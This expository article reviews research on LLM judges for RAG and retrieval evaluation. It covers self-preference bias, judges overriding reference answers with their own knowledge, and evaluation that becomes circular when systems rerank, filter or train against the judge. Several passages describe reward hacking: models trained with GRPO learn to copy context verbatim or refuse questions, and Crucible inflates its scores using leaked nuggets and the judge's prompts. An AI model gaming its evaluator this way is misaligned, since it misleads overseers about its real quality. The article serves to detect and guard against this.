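judge's score = a + β × (human score) + γ × own + λ × family

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model from its family wrote it. The constant a is the judge's general leniency, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. γ is the judge's preference for its own answers, and λ is its preference for answers by other models in its family. In the paper's example, a is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the one by an unrelated model and 0.65 to its own.

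The researchers fitted the formula to 5,364 answers from nine models, each with three human ratings on six qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and both GPT and Claude judges favoured answers from their own model families. Older Claude models showed almost no preference for themselves. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than people did, especially on faithfulness. The preferences were small, but so were the differences between good models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the self-preference.

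The human ratings were noisy, with an average alpha of only 0.28. If they missed real differences in quality, γ would include those differences. But the results were similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from a model family that was neither judging nor being judged.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the simple measure can mislead. Four families of open models compared pairs of answers to 194 open-ended prompts. When judging its own family, a model saw only the answers of a larger or smaller relative, never its own. The fair measure compares how often a family's own judge chose that family's answers with how often the other judges chose them. The simple measure, which can be calculated from the published figures, compares how often one judge chose its own family's answers with how often it chose those of other families.

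| Family | Chosen by its own judge | Chosen by other judges | Fair measure | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

The measures are in percentage points, calculated before rounding. Qwen's and Yi's judges favoured their own families equally, but the simple measure makes Qwen's look very biased and Yi's impartial because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Text from its own family was about twice as predictable per word to each judge, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

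Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose subtracting γ and λ from later scores. Estimating γ and λ requires human scores, and the new answers must resemble the old ones. Without human scores, they recommend a panel of judges from several model families. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel changed 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a balanced panel. A simpler precaution is to use a judge from a family that isn't in the comparison.

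### Holding the answer fixed

The two studies above mostly asked which answers were better, which leaves room for taste. Checking an answer against its sources leaves less. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested whether judges of RAG answers miss errors in their own model's work:

1. A language model changes one fact wherever it appears in the retrieved passages. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games becomes 35%.
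2. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each write an answer from the altered passages.
3. The same three models judge every answer against the original passages, without being told about the change.

An answer that repeats the 35% is therefore wrong by the passages the judges see. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

Δ = (1 if its own model flagged an error, otherwise 0) − (share of the other two judges that flagged one)

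If GPT misses an error in its own answer and the other two judges catch it, Δ is −1. Because all three judge the same answer, differences in quality or style between writers cancel out.

In the main analysis of 275 questions, the judges were about as likely to catch a planted error in their own model's answer as in another's. On answers that repeated the false fact, the average difference (Δ) was −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7).

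The averages for single models look less reassuring, at −3.8 for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini, mostly because some judges were stricter than others with every model's answers. Gemini caught 85–91% of the errors, whichever model wrote the answer, while the other two caught 78–86%. Adjusting the published rates for the judges' strictness and for differences between the models that wrote the answers leaves less than one point for any model.

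When answers avoided the false fact, judges still flagged their own model's answers 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. Selvam and Ghosh argue that this isn't leniency, because such answers can contain other errors. A human reviewer checked 25 flags on such answers and found no false alarms. Of these flags, 22 pointed to real errors, two came from labelling mistakes and one was unclear. But if the flags are usually right, a judge that raises fewer of them on its own model's answers may well be missing real errors. The evidence against a large bias on planted errors is stronger than the evidence against a small bias on natural errors.

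Other studies have found little bias. Selvam and Ghosh cite a 2025 study by Yen-Shan Chen and others that found no significant self-preference in fact-centred RAG. Yu and colleagues cite Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), who found no general preference among relevance judges for text written by language models. For faithfulness, a judge's overall accuracy probably matters more than its model family.

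### Relying on the judge's own knowledge

A language model that judges faithfulness may rely on what it learned in training instead of the context. It might then reject a supported claim or accept an unsupported one that happens to be true.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of this problem, in which judges were given a reference answer instead of the context. They replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to mark answers by the reference alone. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they might replace Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with an unrelated person. Half the answers matched the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

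On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 99% to 77% when the reference answers were replaced with plausible alternatives, and from 98.5% to 50% when they were replaced with unrelated ones. The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, which suggests that the judge's own knowledge caused the errors. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 percentage points.

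The researchers tried several prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows the accuracy lost when the reference was wrong, averaged over four datasets.

| Prompt | Plausible replacement | Unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14 points | 36 points |
| Stronger instruction to follow the reference | 12 | 24 |
| Worked examples | 16 | 34 |
| Written reasoning | 8 | 39 |
| Written reasoning, several attempts combined | 6 | 41 |

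Plausible replacements are closer to what happens in RAG, where an outdated page might give 45 days instead of 30. Written reasoning helped most with these replacements, but no prompt solved the problem. Changing the model helped more. With unrelated replacements on one dataset, Qwen3 30B lost 29 points without built-in reasoning and 7 with it. Lee and colleagues also suggest training judges on such conflicts but haven't tested this.

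*Task Matters* (2025) found signs of the same fault in GPT-4o, whose kappa with people was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between people. The paper warns that stronger models could be worse, but its evidence is how GPT-5.2 answered questions, not how it performed as a judge. The GPT-5 result is more direct evidence and suggests that the problem is shrinking.

The risk that a judge won't follow the reference also depends on the subject. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, judges followed it more reliably for facts that change quickly. A model is unlikely to have firm knowledge of one shop's return policy, so the shop faces less risk than a medical service. Either could test its judge by changing a fact in the context and checking whether the judge accepts an answer that repeats the change.

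### Partial support and refusals

Judges can be too lenient with an answer that is partly right. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, judges flagged 85% of the answers that gave only the false fact, but 67% of those that gave both the false fact and the original one. Only 45 answers gave both, and some of the misses may be labelling mistakes, since the reviewer checked nine missed errors and confirmed only six. The usual remedy is a more detailed prompt. In the FACTS Grounding tests, judges given more detailed prompts caught more errors but usually raised more false alarms.

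Refusals cause trouble because the verdict depends on how the judge interprets them. In the same experiment, judges flagged the reply in 38% of verdicts on refusals and passed it in the rest. Many of the flags may be fair, because a reply that says the passages don't contain the answer is false if the original passages do contain it. But a developer who wants a cautious assistant may prefer to count such a reply as harmless.

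How a judge scores refusals can change a ranking, because models refuse at different rates. Grok refused or reported insufficient evidence for 25% of questions, and GPT for 5%. If a judge flags 38% of refusals, Grok loses about nine points and GPT about two, whereas neither loses any if the judge passes them all.

Selvam and Ghosh recommend reporting results separately for each type of answer. In their data, refusals and answers that pointed out conflicting evidence accounted for 176 of the 209 flags that their automatic labels counted as false alarms. Separate reporting shows where the labels and the judges disagree, but Selvam and Ghosh didn't test whether it brings scores closer to human ones.

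## Systems that are built or trained to suit their judge

Most tests of a judge use answers from systems that were developed without it. In practice, developers use the judge's scores to decide what to change, and some put the judge inside the system to filter answers or train the model that writes them. This can improve the answers, but it can also raise the scores by more than the improvement justifies.

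The judge passed 168 of the 200 answers in the first section's table, and the human found 148 of those faithful. Suppose the shop now runs this judge on every answer and shows customers only those that pass. The table below adds a weaker writer model, whose answers are faithful half the time, and assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on them.

| | Judge's score | Share faithful, by human labels |
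|---|---|---|
| First model, unfiltered | 84% | 78% |
| First model, filtered | 100% | 88% |
| Weaker model, unfiltered | 70% | 50% |
| Weaker model, filtered | 100% | 68% |

Filtering improves the first model's answers by 10 percentage points, but its score from the judge rises by 16. Both models now score 100%, although one is about 20 points more faithful. The evaluation is circular because the system uses the same signal as the judge that scores it.

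### The case for replacing human assessors

Circularity does the most damage when nobody checks the judge against people any more. The argument for doing without human assessors has three premises:

1. The judge ranked past systems much as people did.
2. It will rank future systems equally well.
3. Its errors don't favour any particular system.

UMBRELA's results at TREC 2024 are the best evidence for the first premise. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* compared four ways to grade passages.

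| Who graded the passages | Topics | Passages per topic for people to read |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 332 |
| People, after UMBRELA removed passages it graded 0 | 29 | 188 |
| People, after the same filtering, who also saw UMBRELA's grades | 30 | 195 |
| UMBRELA alone | 301 | 0 |

UMBRELA's ranking of the 77 runs was close to the fully manual one. Combining UMBRELA with human assessors did not visibly improve this agreement, so the study concludes that the extra human work has no obvious benefit. This conclusion is tentative, because people graded different topics under each procedure.

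Automated judging saves a lot of human work. Soboroff (2024) reports in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a typical TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks. People graded about 9,000 passages in the fully manual procedure, while UMBRELA graded about 108,000. Using 11 times as many topics also cuts the chance variation in a system's average score to about a third, but does not reduce bias.

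Soboroff cites a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees, which found that human assessors often disagreed about relevance but that their disagreements didn't affect the order of the systems. Perhaps a model could also replace an assessor without changing the ranking, but this depends on its errors being unrelated to how the systems work. Disagreements between people probably have little to do with how a retriever works, whereas a model's errors may favour retrievers that use a similar model.

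The first premise is also weaker for the best systems. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, Clarke and Dietz report a tau of only 0.51 between UMBRELA's and human rankings of the top 20 systems. The top system by UMBRELA's grades came fifth by human grades, and the top system by human grades came sixth by UMBRELA's. A researcher who claims to have built the best retriever depends on these comparisons. However, the top systems had similar scores, so a second group of human assessors might also have reordered many of them. Clarke and Dietz don't measure how often that would happen.

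### The judge as a ceiling

Soboroff objects that judging passages and retrieving them are the same task, since both involve predicting which passages are relevant. A retriever that sorted passages by the judge's grades would get a perfect score. A retriever that is right where the judge is wrong therefore loses points.

Suppose the shop's collection contains three passages about returning a laptop:

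- P1: "Customers may return class B goods within 30 days."
- P2: "Laptops are class B goods."
- P3: "The service desk on the ground floor takes laptop returns."

People mark P1 and P2 as relevant. The judge misses the link between them and marks P1 and P3 instead.

| Retriever's order | nDCG with human labels | nDCG with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| P1, P3, P2 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

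Human labels also limit the performance an evaluation can measure, because a retriever that corrected an assessor's mistake would lose points. Soboroff accepts this limit because the aim is to match human understanding, but sees no reason to match a model's.

The ceiling matters less while systems are far below it. Soboroff proves that no ranking can beat the perfect score, but the judge could still rank two mediocre retrievers correctly. He also argues that a newer, better model will score worse than the old one. That holds if the old model both wrote the labels and ranks the passages, but the newer model could still outscore every other system. The problem grows if researchers keep using old labels. GPT-4o graded the passages in 2024, so a stronger model from 2026 is marked wrong wherever it disagrees with those grades.

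Soboroff allows an exception for a judge that has information the systems lack. In 2007, Büttcher and others trained a classifier on human labels for the test queries and used it to label the remaining documents. A judge that has human-written nuggets, or passages that people have graded for the same query, has a similar advantage. It loses the advantage if the systems get the same information.

In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues labelled random documents from the pool (the documents that the competing systems had ranked highly) as relevant. With these labels, the best systems looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained that random selection had favoured documents that many systems retrieved, so the best systems lost credit for relevant documents that the others had missed.

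### Reranking with the judge

Clarke and Dietz tested the second premise with a run that Clarke's team designed to exploit an automatic judge and submitted to TREC 2024. The team collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a language model compare the highest-graded passages in pairs. The run ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades but 28th under human grades.

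They then simulated every team using UMBRELA by sorting each system's passages by the grades UMBRELA had already given them. They ranked the systems again, once by human grades and once by UMBRELA's. The table gives the tau between those two rankings.

| Systems compared | As submitted | After reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
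| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

The tau of 0.89 that supporters of UMBRELA cite covers all 75 systems in this analysis, so the fair comparison is the drop from 0.84 to 0.63. With that drop, UMBRELA and people disagreed on 18% of pairs of systems instead of 8%. Among the top 15 and top 20, reranking lowered tau by only 0.07, because agreement was already poor. The −0.40 is less dramatic than it looks because it comes from five systems, which make only ten pairs. UMBRELA ordered seven of those pairs differently from people.

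The scores are stronger evidence of circularity than the systems' order. After reranking, twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. Chance could explain much of the disagreement about their order, since their scores with human grades were within 0.04 of each other on 27 topics, but not why all twelve scored about 0.25 higher with UMBRELA's grades.

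Reranking also consistently raised the systems' scores based on human grades. In another of the team's runs, reranking the track's baseline with a language model moved it from 9th to 4th place when ranked by human grades. Banning judges from retrieval systems would therefore mean giving up a useful method. The shop could rerank passages with UMBRELA, but it would then need another way to measure the improvement.

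The third premise fails here as well, because UMBRELA's errors favour any system that reranks with it. Clarke and Dietz also quote Balog, Metzler and Qin, who found "a clear and substantial bias" towards rankers based on language models. Using the same model for writing and judging isn't necessarily as harmful. Selvam and Ghosh found little sign that judges miss planted errors in their own model's answers, but the judge hadn't filtered those answers first.

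### Knowing the nuggets and prompts

Human-written nuggets should offer some protection, because a system can't copy a list it has never seen. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when that protection fails. Its RAG system, Crucible, writes its own nuggets from the retrieved documents, finds sentences that answer them, and assembles the sentences into a report with citations.

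The researchers tested Crucible on 19 report requests from TREC 2024, for which people had written all the nuggets without a language model. The judge was Auto-ARGUE, an automated version of the ARGUE method. Both Crucible and the judge used Llama 3.3 70B. They then let Crucible use the judge's prompts, which are often public, and the human-written nuggets.

| What Crucible used | Change in the automatic scores |
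|---|---|
| The judge's citation prompt, to remove unsupported sentences | Citation support rose by 18–20% |
| The human-written nuggets instead of its own | Nugget recall rose by 44–59% |
| The nuggets and the judge's prompts | Recall, nuggets per sentence, share of relevant sentences and citation support all reached 0.97–0.99 |

The last row is a deliberate extreme, because Crucible had the exact list of nuggets. When the researchers inspected the sentences, they found that these did contain the nuggets, so the judge's verdicts weren't necessarily wrong. But nuggets are only a sample of what a good report should cover, so a system that knows the list can leave out everything else and still get a perfect score.

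The study can't show how much of the gain was real. The researchers compared two reports for one request, about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, and disagreed about which had more relevant facts. One researcher thought the citations in the filtered report were more faithful, which suggests that filtering helped.

A system can also guess some nuggets even if they haven't leaked. For the Roundup request, Crucible came up with the human assessor's question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Guessing is probably easier when a language model drafts the official list and people only edit it, since another model may produce a similar draft.

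Dietz and colleagues also entered TREC 2025. In the RAGTIME track, filtering with the judge's citation prompt raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99 under the automatic judge. Their methods all scored between 0.97 and 0.99 in that track. In the RAG track, where people checked the citations, their methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80.

The researchers conclude that they exposed a weakness in the judge. That is plausible, but the two tracks used different requests and scoring rules, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 doesn't measure how much the score was inflated. Human labels for the same RAGTIME reports, before and after filtering, would show how much of the rise from 0.83 was real.

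### Training on the judge's criteria

Training can exploit a judge more thoroughly than filtering can, because training changes what the model writes. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained writer models on word-matching measures that take little compute and stand in for the criteria judges use. Many of the trained models learned to copy the context verbatim.

On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the models trained with the study's own software averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more were usually less accurate (r = −0.74). The accuracy figures count only answers the model states itself, so a reader might still have found some answers in the copied text. A faithfulness judge would have rated that text highly because the context supports it.

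Copying also affected which answers received a score. RAGAS returned no faithfulness score for 28–41% of answers from the models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. Its averages for the copying models therefore cover fewer answers.

A penalty for bad formatting, tried as a remedy, made copying worse. The share of copied text was 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 with a step that cleaned up the text. Other tricks did less harm. Models kept their accuracy when they repeated the question in a marked part of the reply or stated an answer before copying. Those replies would be cluttered, but readers would still get the answer.

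Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, explain why a faithfulness reward encourages copying. Their reward, R, is the share of sentences that a MiniCheck classifier finds supported. If ρ is the share of sentences that the model copied, s_c the share of copied sentences with support, and s_a the share of the model's own sentences with support, then:

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

According to RAGTruth's human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the models' own sentences were unsupported. At those rates, the reward R is 0.88 for a model that copies nothing, 0.93 for one that copies half its sentences and 0.98 for one that copies everything. A model can therefore raise its reward by copying more, without making its own sentences more reliable.

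The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. A sentence counts as empty if the classifier accepts it from the question alone. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures whether the answer contains the reference answers.

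| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

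All three kinds of training raised the reward and lowered exact match. The copying penalty stopped most of the copying, but the model then refused most questions. Penalising one shortcut evidently isn't enough if others still raise the reward.

Pham and colleagues therefore changed the reward. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it, the classifier doesn't accept it when given only the question, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with all other sentences written for the same question, so a copied sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer.

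They tested this reward on four models and five collections, using judges not used in training. At the median, the share of the models' own sentences without support fell by 38%, and the number with support rose by 46%. Human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. But two language models that compared whole answers rated the trained models' answers only about as good as the untrained models' answers. The method also isn't right for every system. The shop, for example, may want its assistant to quote the returns policy word for word, because a paraphrase could change the terms.

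A judge's accuracy on a test set is also a poor guide to how well it will work in training. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four entailment classifiers as rewards for a medical RAG system. Their usefulness depended on how their scores were distributed during training, not on their accuracy on held-out examples. In GRPO, a classifier that gives all eight answers to a question the same score gives the system nothing to learn from, however accurate it is elsewhere.

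### Why validation expires

When researchers validate a judge, they compare it with people on the systems that exist at the time. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that this validation expires as new systems adopt the judge:

1. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people on a set of systems, few of which use such a judge.
2. Developers build the judge into their systems, which really does improve them.
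3. The judge now scores systems that share its signal, so its agreement with people falls.
4. Companies and researchers adopt worse systems because those systems scored better.

A system can end up suited to its judge even if nobody cheats. Its developer might rerank passages with a prompt similar to the judge's, or train on labels from the same model the judge uses, without knowing how the evaluation works.

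Good evidence supports the first two steps, the reranking simulation supports the third, and the fourth is a prediction. It's unclear how quickly a judge's validation goes out of date, because the simulation assumed that every team adopted the judge at once and used its exact grades. The organisers of TREC 2025 still found a high correlation between automatic and manual rankings of retrieval runs, which is reassuring for 2025 but doesn't guarantee the same result for later systems.

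Dietz sets four conditions for relying on a judge:

- The judge is independent of the systems it scores, with no shared model family, prompts or training signal.
- It answers narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall score.
- It relies on something that a language model can't guess, such as human-written nuggets.
- People keep checking it on current systems.

Evaluators can control the last three, but the first also depends on what developers do. A team that tests only its own assistant can keep the system and the judge separate more easily than TREC can, because it controls both.

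### Which safeguards hold up

Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation on platforms such as TIRA, which lets organisers run submitted software on data that the developers can't see. TREC Auto-Judge uses TIRA. Blind evaluation keeps the nuggets and labels from leaking, so systems can't copy them directly, but a system can still predict what they contain.

So far, the guesses seem far from perfect, since replacing Crucible's own nuggets with the human ones raised recall by 44–59%. Secret human nuggets therefore still offer protection, though this may weaken as models get better at predicting what people will ask. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the nuggets.

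A second judge model can reveal that a system has adapted to the first. In the example at the start of this section, both filtered models scored 100%. A second judge with the same error rates, but independent errors, would pass 89% of the stronger model's filtered answers and 79% of the weaker model's, which restores the correct order. If it made the same mistakes as the first judge, it would pass all of them. A second judge is therefore useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's, which a developer can check on answers that people have labelled.

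A narrow win under one judge can also disappear under another, so it isn't reliable on its own. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of 30 questions that the sources only partly answered, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own answers 0.10 higher than another model's (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19). With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the difference was −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08). The researchers attributed most of the change to Haiku being a lenient judge in general, and both judges came from the same model family, so this is weak evidence of self-preference.

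Dietz objects that developers can build most safeguards into their systems too. If the evaluation averages three judges, the system can filter its answers with the same three. If the evaluation varies the judge's prompt, the system can look for answers that pass every version. The objection is strong against any safeguard that developers can run themselves, but weaker against secret labels, which a system can only imitate, and against a judge that developers never use while building the system.

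Fresh human labels are the hardest safeguard for developers to build into a system, because even if they train it on last year's labels, they can't make this year's assessors a component of it. A system might still learn to write answers that persuade assessors who don't read the sources closely, but new labels test current systems, which an old validation study can't do.

For TREC, this means paying assessors every year, though not necessarily for every topic. They could label a sample of passages and answers from the current systems, including systems that use a judge, and organisers could use the automatic scores only where they still agree with the assessors' labels. A language model could also be used to look for assessors' mistakes, as Soboroff suggests, but he warns that people tend to trust a computer's suggestion too readily.

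The shop can do something similar on a small scale. It should use one judge for development and keep another for the final test. It should also track answer length, copied text, refusals and missing scores, because a sudden change in any of these may show that a system is scoring higher without answering better. After tuning, people should label a random sample of the answers that the development judge passed. In the 200-answer table, 12% of the passed answers were unfaithful. Filtering alone wouldn't change that share, so a clear rise would mean either that the new version writes worse answers or that it has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Labelling 100 answers at two minutes each takes a little over three hours and would probably reveal a rise from 12% to 25%.
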